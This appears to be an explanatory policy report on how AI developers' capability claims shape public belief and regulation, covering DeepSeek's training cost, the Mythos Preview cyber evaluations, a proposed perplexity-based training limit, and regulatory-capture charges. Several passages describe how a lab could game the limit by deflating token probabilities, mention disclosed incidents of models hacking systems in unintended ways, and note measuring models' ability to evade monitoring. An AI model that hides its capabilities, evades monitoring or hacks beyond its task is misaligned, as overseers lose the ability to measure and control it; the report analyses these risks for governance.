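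The study measured the models' answers but not their effect on readers' beliefs. To measure that effect, researchers could randomly assign people to ask one of several companies' models about the same incident and then rate how serious it was. It might help if a chatbot disclosed that its own maker is the subject of the story, as Claude models already did in a small share of answers. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants got a general warning before talking to a model that tried to change their minds, and in one study others also learned the model's motives. The intervention helped protect participants against persuasion.

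### Complacency, over-reliance and disbelief

Some people who worry about misstatements predict that understating a danger makes the public complacent. The experiments with warnings partly support this, because readers who saw no warning worried less than those who did, at least for the next few minutes. But nobody in these experiments had to act on the worry, and Jain's poll suggests that many people who expect the worst still rank other issues higher. A closer test would use a real launch post that omits an unfavorable result from the system card, and add that result to half of the copies.

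Studies support each step of the prediction that hype leads to over-reliance, but they mostly used laboratory tasks. In 2019, Ming Yin and colleagues reported that people's trust in a model depended on both the accuracy they were told it had and the accuracy they observed. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people with high trust in an AI assistant were more likely to accept its wrong advice. So a false accuracy figure such as Workado's 98% should lead some customers to accept more errors, especially when they can't easily see the product's mistakes. For example, a teacher who runs an essay through an AI detector usually doesn't find out whether the result was right.

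The idea that false alarms make people doubt later warnings has the least support from research on AI, and the best evidence for it comes from tornado warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States kill and injure more people in areas that have had more false alarms. AI warnings differ because most people can't tell when one has proved false. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite this as a false alarm, but public concern about AI has grown since then, and most people probably never heard of it. Researchers could test the idea by telling half of a sample about the GPT-2 case and then showing everyone the same new warning.

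## Tracing the effect on policy

Officials can act on a company's claim that most of the public never hears. To trace that influence, a researcher finds the claim in an official document or debate, works out whether officials would have decided differently without it, and then checks whether the evidence available at the time supported it.

The middle step is the hardest, because officials usually have several reasons for a decision. Earlier drafts of the policy help, and so does the reason a government gives to the companies it is regulating. The last step has to rely on the evidence available when the company made its statement, so a company that warned of a danger on good evidence didn't mislead anyone, even if the danger never arrived.

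### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model that put the cost of training at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this from 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The figures are consistent, since the 2,048 chips DeepSeek said it used would run that many hours in about 57 days.

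DeepSeek wrote that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips, which would be about $60 million for 2,048 chips at perhaps $30,000 each. It didn't include the extra training that turned V3 into R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, though the company later put the cost of that training at only about $294,000.

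On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Some people argued that if a Chinese lab could match American models for $6 million, export controls on chips had failed and should be dropped. Others argued that the same failure meant the controls should be tightened. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, argued for tighter controls in an essay that month. He wrote that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the industry's usual rate of improvement, and that the company reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion.

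The claim was part of the debate, but it is hard to find a decision that depended on it. The United States had already banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023 and issued its broadest chip rule a week before R1 came out. The main new restriction came in April 2025, when the government began requiring a license to sell China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. According to Nvidia's filing with the SEC, the government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The filing doesn't mention training costs. DeepSeek's success gave members of Congress a reason to ask for limits on the H20, but they would probably have asked for them even if V3 had cost $50 million.

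The figure was accurate for what it measured, as far as anyone outside DeepSeek can tell, and DeepSeek had disclosed what it left out. The mistake was to compare the cost of one training run with an American company's total spending. This matters for export controls because a lab that needs 2,000 chips for its final run may need many times more for the experiments it uses to design that run.

### Mythos Preview and the June order

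Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview had a quicker effect. Within days, the model prompted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, to meet the heads of large US banks to discuss the risk of cyberattacks.

The link to the Mythos Preview announcement is less clear for the executive order that Trump signed on June 2, which asks developers to let the government review powerful models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration described this as voluntary collaboration. PPC Land called it a revival of the safety review Trump had abolished 17 months earlier. The order also sets up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity and aims to harden government and private computer systems "against external threats" (quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). These cybersecurity provisions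 are consistent with a response to Mythos Preview, and the administration, which had opposed such reviews, changed its mind within eight weeks of the announcement.

Even so, a similar order would likely have come without Anthropic's announcement. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found at the end of April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview. Officials would therefore have faced the same problem within weeks, perhaps with less warning. The announcement probably brought the order forward and may have shaped it.

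The drafts show another influence more clearly, that of objections from the industry and from the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. According to PPC Land, a May draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the signed order, which followed these objections, gives it 30. Trump canceled a signing event in May because he disliked the text, and said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China.

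The UK institute also ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and published the results within a week of the announcement. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed the attack before. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%, but even 7% is alarming because an attacker can keep trying. The institute warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the test could not show whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

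Anthropic's warning was therefore broadly accurate given the evidence at the time, as later checks of the software flaws it reported also suggest. A bank that improved its defenses in response acted sensibly, but an official who concluded that the model could break into any bank went beyond what Anthropic or the institute had shown.

### The calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. That same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

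The first official document to follow was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too, and report to an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and none of the layers limits how fast a company may build stronger models.

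The accord says that companies should ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links that language to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. If that is right, admitted incidents affected the text more than forecasts of disaster did. The calls for a slowdown had little effect on it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also rejected calls for cooperation with China, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

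### A limit based on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed a number that companies could use to slow down together. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half and the correct word after that a probability of one eighth, its perplexity over the two words is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4.

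Pachocki suggested common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross each limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed such limits on November 30, with safeguards required before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

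OpenAI also published its own figures, as logarithms. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. This gain seems small for such a large difference in ability, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which number. OpenAI forecasts more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68.

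Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data but gave three objections to a limit based on it. The most important is that perplexity measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It doesn't measure reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks such as coding and gets rewards for success. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives the scores Kaplan used, which come from Anthropic's own index of overall ability.

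| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) | Anthropic's ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3, the stronger one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore not have restricted most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

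*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favor the model that predicts more accurately. Suppose one model always ranks the correct word first but gives it a probability of only 40%. A second model gives the correct word a probability of 90% in eight cases out of ten. In the other two, it gives the correct word 30% and ranks a wrong word first. The second model makes more mistakes but has the better (lower) perplexity, about 1.4 compared with 2.5 for the first.

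Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure with almost no effort. His third is that limiting pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had already listed the first problem among his proposal's weaknesses and had also asked for "other measurements". Kaplan's table is therefore a strong argument against relying on perplexity alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's proposal. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much a cap on perplexity alone could slow progress. Among models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as ability at the frontier. If the same held for the leading labs,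 a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result applies so directly to those labs, and labs under a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

### Why a limit rewards understatement

A company normally wants its model to look strong, but a company near a capability-based limit on training wants its model to look weak, because a worse score lets it train for more months.

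Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that even an extremely capable model would have infinite perplexity if it never produced the letter "Z", because it would give zero probability to something that does occur. Anyone would notice that trick, but a subtler version would work nearly as well. Suppose one token in every hundred is a line break, and a company trains its model to give line breaks a millionth of their proper probability. That adds about 0.14 to the logarithm of perplexity, enough to make a model at 0.76 look like GPT-4. The company could later reverse the change with a few lines of code.

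A company could also understate by accident, or in ways that aren't clearly cheating. Models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model needs 100 tokens for a passage and another needs 80, and both predict the passage equally well. If the first has a loss of 0.8 per token, the second has a loss of 1.0. Measuring loss per character fixes this problem. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test for all the labs, but they mention changes to the training data or objective that would be harder to judge.

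Customers can't catch false claims about a pretrained model, because companies sell the finished model and rarely let anyone test the raw one. Buyers may discover a false benchmark score as soon as they try the product, but a false perplexity figure could last for years unless an auditor or employee exposed it. Companies may cheat when passing a test is worth a lot of money. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize emissions tests, and on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

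OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures when nothing depended on them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic included three unreleased models, and that the latest, from November, is markedly stronger than Fable 5.2. This was generous, and it shows how much a limit based on such figures would depend on systems that outsiders can't try. Once a loss figure could halt a training run, companies would have much more to lose by publishing it.

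Kaplan would add three measures to perplexity: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. It is harder to lower all four without making the model less useful. But companies would report these too. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was a statement about how much AI speeds up AI research.

A computing-power threshold that once seemed to single out the strongest models may no longer do so. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train in a single run. That is the threshold in California's reporting law. The law also counts later training, so it may still cover those models.

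Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain some time and could improve with use. They note that Pachocki doesn't say who that third party would be. They also worry that labs would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then make very rapid progress once it was relaxed or broken. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted the proposal, so it is too soon to ask what decisions it has changed.

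### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulations to suit themselves. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported that he used the term again to describe the plan Amodei published in November 2026. Under that plan, frontier labs would face mandatory risk assessments and outside tests, and the government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

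The charge deserves consideration because exaggerated warnings could help to pass a rule that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. If complying cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 10%.

A rule can bind every company and still hurt the proposer's rivals more, so the usual defense, that the rule would also bind the proposer, is incomplete. Amodei made a version of this defense in 2025, when he pointed out that Anthropic had supported California's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that many of Anthropic's customers are start-ups. The better test is to compare what the rule costs the company proposing it with what it costs that company's closest competitors.

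By that test, the waiting period doesn't look like regulatory capture. A lab with a three-month lead may lose it by having to wait three months, while a start-up far behind the frontier may not have to wait at all. The power to block training is more open to abuse, since an agency friendly to the leading labs could use it against a newcomer. A perplexity limit would favor the company best at gaming it.

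CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes an antitrust suit, filed on September 18, with a different accusation. The suit alleges that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid AI subscriptions worth less. Labs risk this accusation if they agree on a limit privately, and Sacks's if they ask the government for one. Neither accusation is evidence of whether the dangerous ability exists. Sacks, a technology investor, and Amodei, who runs a technology company, both have money at stake, so officials would do better to look at the tests.

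### What each error costs

If officials believe an overstatement, they may write rules for abilities that don't exist. Companies then spend money on pointless safeguards, useful products arrive late, and officials have less time for real problems. If officials believe an understatement, they may have no rule in place when an ability arrives.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs $2 billion and would prevent an attack that would do $50 billion of damage. The rule is worth having if the chance of the attack is above 4%. If the true chance is 10% but officials believe it is 2% because companies understated their models' capabilities, they drop a rule that would have saved a net $3 billion on average. If the true chance is 2% but officials believe it is 10% because companies overstated those capabilities, they adopt a rule that loses a net $1 billion on average.

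In this example, understatement costs more than overstatement, but a more expensive rule or a smaller attack would reverse that. Officials can also undo a mistaken rule by repealing it, though they are often slow to, whereas nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. That is a reason to prefer rules with an expiry date and a test for renewal when the evidence is poor.

### What governments can test for themselves

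Governments that can run their own tests depend less on a company's word, but few can test the most advanced models. The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the strongest public tester, with a budget of around £66 million a year. Its work on Mythos Preview shows what such a body can do within days, but it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it had a different name. Congress let it spend up to $10 million that year. That would pay for about 208 test runs at $48,000 each, the cost of GPT-6 Astra's most expensive run on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, with almost nothing left for staff. In September 2025, the center tested DeepSeek's models and found that one American model cost 35% less to use for similar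 performance. It could not have checked the $5.6 million training cost this way, because testing a finished model doesn't show how much was spent to train it.

The European Union's AI Office has stronger legal powers, since it can demand access to a model to evaluate it. In the United States, the June order gives officials 30 days with a model if its developer agrees. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

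Larsen and colleagues say that auditors enforcing a perplexity limit would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. To enforce such a limit, a government would need people at every frontier lab with the employee-like access that Anthropic has promised outside evaluators. It would also need the power to keep them there when a company wanted them to leave.
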